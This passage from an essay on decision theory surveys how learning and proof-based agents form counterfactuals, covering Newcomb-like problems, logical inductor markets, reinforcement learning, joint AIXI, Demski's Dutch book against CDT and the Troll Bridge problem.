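Garrabrant's larger worry is the one that the security guard illustrates. An agent can take an action because it looks best or because it is exploring, and the two may have different consequences. He changes the payoff so that the agent gets the value of its note plus 100 times the probability that its own beliefs gave to its taking the $5. This is like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows exactly as much as the agent. If ε is 1%, the payoffs, leaving out a scaling factor, are:

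| | The agent usually takes the $5 | The agent usually takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 today | 5 + 99 = 104 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Takes the $10 today | 10 + 99 = 109 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The better habit is to take the $5, which usually yields 104 instead of 11. But the agent learns by comparing its payoffs on days it explores with its payoffs on other days, so it compares entries within a column. The $10 pays 5 more in both columns, so the agent learns to take it and ends up with about 11.

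The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Even if the agent starts by cooperating, its random defections earn more than cooperating because the opponent doesn't predict them. So the agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting.

What the agent learns depends on how much the predictor knows. If she could foresee even the agent's exploratory choices, she would expect it to take the $5 on exactly the days when it did. Taking the $5 would then pay $105 and taking the $10 would pay $10, so the same agent would learn to prefer the $5.

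But a powerful predictor doesn't always help. In another of Garrabrant's problems, the agent sees a random bit before it chooses. If the bit is 1, it gets a $100 bonus if the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 on a 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5 dollars. An agent that learns from its payoffs takes the $10 both times and gets $10. When the bit is 0, taking the $5 earns it $5 less, and when the bit is 1, nothing it does can change how it would have acted on a 0. UDT selects the better policy, but Garrabrant says nobody knows how to apply it to a logical inductor, which has no fixed set of initial beliefs to go back to.

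### Promises instead of counterfactuals

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem with void bets by not valuing the untaken action at all. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions, chooses one option each time and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

They motivate this with a decision they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ is worth ½. Option a₁ is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀, and 0 if it chooses a₁. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would choose, and so would know that the other one was better. No deterministic agent can know this and still choose the better option.

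In place of counterfactuals, the theory uses hypotheses. In each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also announces an estimate of the reward it will get. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not be higher than its actual rewards, on average and in the long run.
- If some hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests show that the rewards fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

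Consider an agent that always takes the $5, for a reward of 0.5, when taking the $10 would give a reward of 1. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and predicts a reward of 1. This is more than the agent's estimate of 0.5, so the agent has to test the hypothesis repeatedly. Every test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to 1. Because it isn't allowed to overestimate, it must then earn 1 on average, which requires taking the $10 almost every time.

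Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, each offering the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford to try again.

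I think the crucial difference from Garrabrant's market is that nobody in the auction can bid an option down. In the market, the wealthy trader could hold the value of the $10 near 0 for free. In the auction, the claim that the $10 pays nothing is a very low bid, and any hypothesis that promises more for the $10 will beat it. A hypothesis could try to keep the agent taking the $5 by promising 1 for it, but it would lose 0.5 each time it won.

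In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent learns to take a₀ almost every time, because a₀ always gives the promised ½ and a₁ gives nothing whenever the agent tries it. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally agree with EDT in such cases, although the agents don't choose by calculating conditional probabilities.

When two of these agents play each other, however, the theory doesn't determine the result. They can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 1 point. The agents could learn to cooperate for 2 points each, or to take turns exploiting each other for an average of 1.5. They can therefore have different but accurate experiences of what follows from defecting.

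The theory's guarantees also apply only to long-run averages, so it gives no guidance on how to make any single decision well and doesn't protect an agent from one ruinous test.

### Which habits can a reinforcement learner keep?

The standard methods of reinforcement learning raise the same issue. In Bell, Linsefors and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), the rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days and treat it as usual, so caution looks good. Once drivers learn that this type of car is always cautious, they start cutting it off.

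Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest value. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box then has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has an expected reward of 10p + 5. The average reward for the policy as a whole is

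p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is therefore to always take one box (p = 1), for a reward of 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes gives a reward 5 higher than taking one. An agent that tries both actions often enough will learn this and take both boxes more often, until p is 0 and its reward is 5.

Their general theorem is that if such an agent keeps exploring and its value estimates become accurate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is at least as good as any other, given that the agent has that policy. Without enough exploration, the agent might settle on one-boxing by luck, because it could stop trying both boxes before it found out that taking both paid more.

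A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary smoothly with the policy, but the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability, which is also the best policy. An agent that takes the action it values most except when it explores can never settle on equal probabilities, so it keeps switching its preferred city. Agents whose choice probabilities change gradually with their values often settle, but Bell and colleagues prove that in some problems they can't either.

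These results depend on a predictor who knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't become harder to predict by randomizing. These versions are ordinary learning problems, in which each action has a fixed average reward and taking one box earns more.

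Bell and colleagues suggested that future agents could learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason for evaluating policies more directly. It implements a small agent for Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst possibility it can't rule out.

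### Agents that predict themselves

All these learners keep records of what followed each action. More ambitiously, an agent could learn a model of the whole world, including itself. AIXI, the standard model of an agent outside its world, treats its actions as inputs that its model does not predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to change this, a "joint AIXI" that looks for programs that would produce its entire history, including its actions.

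When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made that action likely, so it treats the action as evidence about what sort of world it is in. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of EDT for agents that act repeatedly. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) had found two natural ways to extend EDT to such agents, but only one way to extend CDT.

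Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple world. Wyeth and Hutter consider one in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice, much as line 3 of the first listing pays whatever note the agent takes. They prove that for some infinite sequences of choices, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the choice, though ordinary AIXI does learn this.

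The result is weaker than it may sound, because it assumes an adversary picks the actions, in a sequence no computer could generate. Wyeth and Hutter make this worst-case assumption because AIXI's own choices are too complex for any of the programs it considers to predict. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also found a partial repair. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since a program might stop and produce nothing. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this works when the environment involves chance is still unknown. Even with the repair, the guarantee covers only what follows the actions the agent takes.

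The deeper problem is that joint AIXI does not include itself among the programs it considers. Some versions of AIXI solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use it. The agent can then be one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, although it still assumes unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on it. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything else will behave. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those it considers, even when other agents are learning at the same time. The agent treats its own choices as evidence about agents like itself, as in EDT. It doesn't need to be told which agents are similar, because universes with similar agents take less code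 to describe (the same code can serve for both), and the agent gives simpler universes more weight from the start.

In the long run, these agents approach what the framework calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to everyone else's. The agents' predictions about what actually happens become accurate, but an agent that never defects gets no direct evidence of what would happen if it did.

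Whether an agent follows EDT or CDT can also depend on how its designer defines the value of its actions, before the agent has learned anything. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain of its own strategy and plans one step ahead. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), one way of defining the value of its actions would make it a kind of causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one.

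### Facts about habits and facts about acts

Learning does find facts. One example is the agent that usually takes the $10 despite a large reward for being expected to take the $5. If we make it take the $5 on a random day, it gets 6 instead of 11. If we build another agent that usually takes the $5, that agent gets 104. Anyone can repeat both experiments, and a realist can fairly say that we discovered the results.

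But suppose the agent took the $10 yesterday and wants to know what it would have got by taking the $5. One experiment suggests $6 and the other suggests $104, but neither tested yesterday's choice. To choose between them, the agent has to decide whether to imagine a single unusual act or a different habit. More data would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't settle which one to use. So experience constrains the agent's model, and can rule out the belief that the $10 pays nothing, but the counterfactual still has to come from the model. Without a predictor, it doesn't matter which one the agent imagines, because it gets $5 for the $5 note either way.

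Counterfactuals are harder to learn for a choice that the agent faces only once. Demski and Garrabrant claim only that an exploring agent can learn realistic counterfactuals if it plays similar games often enough. Someone, or something in the agent, has to judge which earlier games were similar. In the security guard case, only reading the code distinguishes an impulsive theft from a habitual one.

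## What makes one set of counterfactuals better than another?

An agent can get its counterfactuals from its own model and still have bad ones. If its model assigns the $10 note a value of zero, it takes the $5 note instead. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to argue that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something in the real world when they decide, and nobody can yet say what it is.

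Their example is someone who knows that she will take the $10. She may have an absurd idea of what the world would be like if she took the $5, perhaps that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still expects to end up with less if she takes the $5. The five-and-ten agent instead takes the $5, knows that it does, and has an absurd idea about taking the $10, which stops it from noticing its mistake. People rarely end up in this position, but formal agents repeatedly do.

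Anyone who says that the model supplies the counterfactuals needs a standard for judging models. We could require that the counterfactuals be right about the action the agent takes, that agents who use them do well, that nobody can exploit those agents for a sure profit, or that the counterfactuals fit the agent's experience.

### Being right about the action taken

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* starts from a single rule. Write C(A|B) for "if B were true, A would be true". Then

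C(A|B) & B → A.

If a counterfactual holds and its "if" part comes true, its "then" part must come true too. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action.

The five-and-ten agent passes this test. It correctly believes that taking the $5 pays $5, and because it never takes the $10, the test doesn't apply to its belief that taking the $10 pays nothing.

The rule is weak, but it counts against CDT in some cases. In Death in Damascus, a man who sets out for Aleppo because CDT's counterfactuals make it look safer relies on a belief that fails as soon as he acts on it. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-box sale also relies on such a belief, since he expects to gain at least 50 cents and loses 25 cents on average. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can still satisfy the rule. If he knows that he will take both, he expects $11,000, which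 is what two-boxers get on average. He also believes that taking one box would have paid $1,000 less, but he never tests that belief.

### Judging by results

Soares evaluates a decision theory as an algorithm, by asking what a machine would do if it followed the theory to the letter. In an exchange that MIRI published in 2017, he explains why such a machine has to consider impossible scenarios. Programmers write code so that only the intended behavior is non-contradictory. For example, they write tax software so that the only non-contradictory way for electricity to flow through the transistors is one that does your tax returns. A decision-making program models the outcome of each possible action and returns the action with the best outcome. It is written this way so that returning a worse action would be contradictory. Soares thinks all decision-making power comes from making outcomes contradictory.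 By this standard, good counterfactuals are the ones that lead the agent to make bad outcomes contradictory.

He applies this to the blackmail letter, which the predictor sends only if the agent either has termites or will pay, but not both. There are four combinations of letter and termites, and the agent's policy determines which two of them can happen:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
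| Agent that would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent that would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The agent can't control whether there are termites, only in which worlds the letter comes. It would be paying $1,000 to receive the letter in the worlds without termites instead of the worlds with them, so it should refuse.

Soares adds that an agent holding the letter should take seriously the possibility that it has no termites, even though that situation is contradictory for an agent that would refuse. The predictor has to imagine the agent in this situation to decide whether to send the letter. The situation never happens because the agent would refuse in it.

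Soares's correspondent thought that cases like Death in Damascus break game theory's ordinary assumptions that rational players have correct expectations and choose the best response to them. Soares replied that "best response" already depends on a choice of counterfactuals. With CDT's counterfactuals, the man can't both predict correctly where he will go and think it the best choice. With FDT's, he expects Death to find him in either city, so he can correctly predict that he will stay in Damascus and think that best because it saves him the journey.

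An obvious worry about judging theories by their results is that someone can design a problem to favor any of them. For example, a predictor could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows FDT. Soares agrees, but says such problems can't help us choose between theories, because we can construct a matching one for each rival. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, by contrast, agents' outcomes depend on what they do.

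Deciding whose results to compare is harder. As Schwarz said, among people who can already see the million, those who take both boxes do better. But among everyone the predictor studies, those who would take one box do better. The payoffs alone don't determine which comparison matters.

We could compare sets of counterfactuals without choosing an outside standard by asking whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents maintain their properties over time, which it calls tiling, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. CDT does badly on this test at least sometimes. Soares and Fallenstein's CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied but not afterward, so whether its counterfactuals pass depends on when we apply the test.

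### Avoiding a sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone is willing to accept one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers use Dutch books to defend the laws of probability. Suppose you think that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. You will then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. You lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

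Demski offers a similar argument against any agent whose counterfactuals disagree with its conditional probabilities. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box may hold $10, and the predictor is perfect. An agent that has not yet decided gives itself a 50% chance of taking one box. By conditional probability, taking one box is worth $10. By CDT's counterfactuals, it is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, because the box is already either full or empty. A bookie can use the difference in two steps:

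1. Before the agent decides, the bookie offers a bet. If the agent takes one box, the bookie will pay it whatever it finds there minus $5. If it takes both, the bet pays nothing. The agent expects the bet to pay 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50, so it buys the bet for $2.
2. While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for $1. The agent now evaluates each action by its counterfactuals. If it took one box, it would find $5 on average, so the bet would pay $5 − $5 = 0. If it took both, the bet would also pay 0. The agent sells.

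The agent is $1 poorer whichever action it takes. The bookie used only numbers that the agent also had, and the agent learned nothing between the two offers. The bookie can use the same method on any action with two different values, as long as the agent thinks it might take that action. Demski concludes that the two values should be equal.

A causal decision theorist can answer that a rational agent knows it will take both boxes, so the first bet is worthless and the agent never buys it. Demski accepts that the argument fails for actions the agent is sure it won't take. But he points out that CDT is meant to apply to everyone, including agents who are unsure what they will do or who sometimes act at random, and those agents accept the loss if they follow it.

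*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, also notes that the loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent in the example had only a 1% chance of taking one box, the first bet would be worth about 10 cents to it. So an agent loses little if its counterfactuals differ from its conditional probabilities only for rare actions. The post raises the question of how much weight such arguments should carry, since both CDT and EDT can lead an agent to make plans that it later abandons.

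Hájek's worry that a bet on your own choice may change the choice applies here too. Demski replies that the bookie can make the bets too small to affect the decision. One reader was not fully satisfied and wanted a model of how the bet and the action influence each other.

The argument shows only that the two values should agree, so CDT need not change. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* mentions philosophers who think that deliberating agents should not treat their own acts as evidence about the past. Taking both boxes would then also have the higher expected value when calculated with conditional probabilities, and the bookie would have nothing to exploit.

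The cosmic ray example seems to show that agreement with conditional probability is a bad standard for counterfactuals, because conditional probability gives taking the $100 a value of −$900. Another reader raised a similar problem for Demski, about a button that the agent would press only if it had a seizure. The reader proposed counting only what the agent tries to do as its action, as Shmin did with the cosmic ray. With that change, the two methods agree about the $100.

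### Troll Bridge

If counterfactual values must equal conditional ones, the simplest policy is to use the conditional ones, as EDT does. Sam Eisenstat's results on the *Troll Bridge* problem show how badly this can go.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The first version in *Troll Bridge* is about an agent that uses proofs, and the troll's test is whether Peano arithmetic is consistent:

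```
def U():
    if A() == "cross" and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() == "cross": return 10
    return 0
```

The agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Like Slepnev's first agent, it is safe from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. It still refuses to cross, for the following reason, which PA can reproduce:

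1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. The agent crosses only if PA has also proved a better payoff for crossing, either 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So a proof of "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" would make that sentence true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

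The agent finds this proof, along with a proof that staying off the bridge pays 0, and doesn't cross.

We can't really blame this agent for not crossing. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its counterfactual is still strange, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge.

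### Refusing at any odds

An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, because it could decide that its logic is very probably sound and risk crossing. In the second version, the agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs and doesn't cross if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

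Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10. Crossing could then never have the higher expected payoff, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. Again, a proof that crossing yields −10 would make that true, so there is such a proof. The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays.

The agent would give up 10 points to avoid the explosion no matter how small the penalty, even a millionth of a point. An agent that thought there was one chance in a thousand of crossing for the dumb reason should value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98.

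Experience doesn't help either. Suppose the agent is a logical inductor that sometimes explores, and the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. According to *Troll Bridge*, such an agent may cross for a long time, getting 10 every time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

A simple learner that only keeps averages can also fail to cross, because the troll punishes it each time it explores. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses at once and its experience confirms that expectation. The logical agents refuse to cross whatever they initially believe about the bridge.

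*Troll Bridge* compares its problem to the smoking lesion, in which EDT advises against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In the troll bridge problem, inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, and crossing is a sign of it. Proof-based agents and EDT agents both treat an action as if it were an observation, adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

One commenter thought the first agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, the commenter argued, it must have proved that crossing is good and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that in chess you have to work out where a move leads before you can call it insane. Otherwise you might avoid a move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because you avoid it.

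Another objection was that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. We can usually adjust the troll to match those details. For example, if the probabilistic agent crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll can blow up the bridge in that case too, and the proof still works.

This is a serious problem for the chicken rule. The rule protects an agent from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common, but it sometimes gives the agent a dumb reason to act, which the troll can exploit. Eisenstat first devised the troll problem as a counterexample to counterfactuals based on proof length, which work much like a chicken rule.

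### Crossing for a good reason

Demski's solution is to keep counterfactuals separate from conditional probabilities, even though the two should agree in the end. In his version of CDT, which covers any theory that uses any kind of counterfactual, an agent's counterfactuals are basic beliefs. The agent does not calculate them from conditional probabilities or derive them from proofs.

Suppose an agent's counterfactual value for crossing is 10 and, as in the argument above, it has a proof that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual value can stay at 10, so it may still cross. It would then be crossing because crossing looked best, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore no longer make that true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

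| | Conditional value of crossing | Counterfactual value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent had the proof | −10 | 10 |
| In fact | 10 | 10 |

The agent never finds the proof because no such proof exists, so the conditional value can stay at 10 and the bookie has no difference to exploit. The two values differ only in a situation that never happens, which is enough to block the argument.

Demski thinks the problem would change if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactuals differed from its conditional probabilities. The troll would then be punishing every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT doesn't cross. No agent could get across, so staying would not be puzzling.

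However, an agent whose counterfactuals need not follow proofs can also ignore useful proofs. In Garrabrant's market, one remedy for the belief that the $10 pays nothing was to let the agent prove from the code what the $10 pays. If that proof had to determine the agent's counterfactual, the troublesome proof about the bridge would have to as well.

Demski also considers letting an agent's probabilities sometimes fail to reflect what it has proved. This can block the argument too, but he finds it unprincipled, because a bookie can profit from the mismatch, and an agent whose probabilities followed its proofs more closely would make worse decisions about the bridge.

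The theory is also unfinished. If counterfactuals had to obey only the rule about the action taken, an agent could keep believing that taking both boxes is better in Newcomb's problem. Demski calls this permissive CDT and rejects it because of his Dutch book. He wants a restrictive version, with further rules that make counterfactuals and conditional probabilities converge as the agent learns, without forcing them to be equal at every moment. He had not worked out those rules. One possibility is to treat a kind of conditional bet as basic. The bookie would refund the bet if the agent didn't take the action, and its price wouldn't have to follow proofs. This would mean giving up the ratio formula for conditional probability even where it is defined, which Demski thinks goes further than most philosophers who treat conditional probability as basic.

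### Fitting with experience

The trouble with permissive CDT becomes clear when an agent faces Newcomb's problem again and again. Using the same small payoffs, Demski compares two hypotheses. The physical hypothesis holds the contents of the box fixed. The logical hypothesis lets the contents vary with the choice. If the agent is 50% likely to take one box, they predict:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
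|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |

Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted and the physical one did not. The agent may still fail to learn from this if the two hypotheses are traders in a market like Garrabrant's, because they can also bet on what taking both boxes would have paid. With conditional contracts, this bet would be void, but with basic counterfactuals, it stays open. Traders who believe the physical hypothesis now reason that the box was full, so taking both would have paid $11. If they have most of the money, they can keep the price near $11. Anyone who bet on $1 has probably lost their money for good, since nobody ever opens both boxes in a round where the agent takes one.

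Demski thinks the logical traders can't make a profit this way, though he lists it as something to verify. In the problem with the two notes, a wealthy trader could keep the value of the $10 near zero because bets on an untaken action were void. Here the false belief survives for the opposite reason, since such bets are never void and no result ever settles them. If the market scored only bets on actions the agent takes, and the agent took each action often enough, traders would lose money on both mistakes.

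Eisenstat once defended the permissive agent, arguing that it might believe the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. Since the agent never takes one box for the money, nothing it sees contradicts this belief. Demski grants that learning is impossible in such a world, but he doesn't think that justifies a method that also fails in the ordinary version of the problem.

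Like Garrabrant, Demski worries that forced exploration would end in disaster. He would rather have the agent experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. For AI systems that people supervise, he suggests that a person could also provide evidence by looking at what the system expects from actions it isn't going to take and correcting the expectations that seem badly wrong. People could then settle bets on untaken actions, but they can check only a few, and they would have to rely on their own counterfactuals to do it.

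### Can we explain counterfactuals without using any?

Leong argues that this reliance is unavoidable because we can understand counterfactuals only from within the counterfactual perspective. Each standard seems to support this. The claim that an agent with other counterfactuals would do better is itself a counterfactual. So is the claim that the agent loses a dollar whichever action it takes, since it takes only one. Even the rule about the action taken is open to this complaint. Demski stated it as the requirement that counterfactuals about what you actually did should yield what actually happened, and Leong replied that this was almost trivial on one reading and circular on another.

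*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by tailcalled (2022), won the $1,000 prize Leong offered for the best post on the idea. In it, tailcalled argued that one piece of code would on average outperform another. A commenter, Martín Soto, objected that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.

One reply to Leong is that causal graphs explain counterfactuals without circularity, since an intervention is just an operation on a graph. Another participant thought this only moved the circularity, because we can still ask why we should use this graph and these interventions. A third said that prediction and counterfactual reasoning use the same mechanism. A model takes an input and returns an output, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the input will ever occur, so we can explain what a model does without mentioning counterfactuals.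 This is a good answer for Alexei, whose game takes inputs. But `universe()` takes no input, so Emmy has to decide what to treat as one before she can use such a model.

Whether the circle matters depends on the problem. Suppose we write two versions of the program with the two notes, one whose `what_if(10)` returns 0 and one whose `what_if(10)` returns 10, and run both. The first gets $5 and the second gets $10. We observe both results, so neither is counterfactual. To conclude that the first program's counterfactuals are worse, we have to assume that comparing the two programs is fair, but few people would dispute that here. With the visible million, people do dispute which agents to compare, so the circle matters.

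### The comparison with probability

Demski long doubted Eisenstat's view that basic counterfactuals solve Troll Bridge, because he thought somebody first had to say which counterfactuals were correct. Thinking about probability changed his mind. Two people can assign different probabilities to rain tomorrow without either being irrational, but no one can rationally assign 60% to rain and 60% to no rain. Probability theory progressed because people worked out such rules without first settling which beliefs were correct. Demski suggests doing the same with counterfactuals, by allowing many and looking for the few rules that separate the rational ones from the rest.

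The comparison with subjective probability shows that counterfactuals can be subjective without being arbitrary, but it gives less reason to expect agreement. If two people start with different probabilities for rain, then under reasonable conditions their forecasts become more alike as they watch the weather, because both can see whether it rained, whatever they believed. But on a day when the agent took the $10, nobody can observe what the $5 would have paid. Experience can bring two agents to agree about that only if they also agree on which other days count as evidence.

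In a later reply to Leong, Demski described his theory as "pretty boring", because people have to look elsewhere for answers to the interesting problems. If counterfactuals should match conditional probabilities, they don't determine what an agent should do about the blackmail letter or the visible million. For those problems, he still hopes to find a form of updateless reasoning that works for agents uncertain about logic. He also suggested thinking of counterfactuals as "constructed rather than real", which he considered subtly different from calling them subjective. He compared them to utility functions, which describe people's actual preferences poorly but help people work out what they want.

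Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that there is one ideal decision theory. Demski's comparison of his two versions of CDT partly supports this doubt. The restrictive agent should learn to take one box in ordinary Newcomb problems, while the permissive agent may never do so. But if a predictor really did reward people only for experimenting, the restrictive agent might be unable to take that possibility seriously, whereas a permissive agent could by luck start out believing it.
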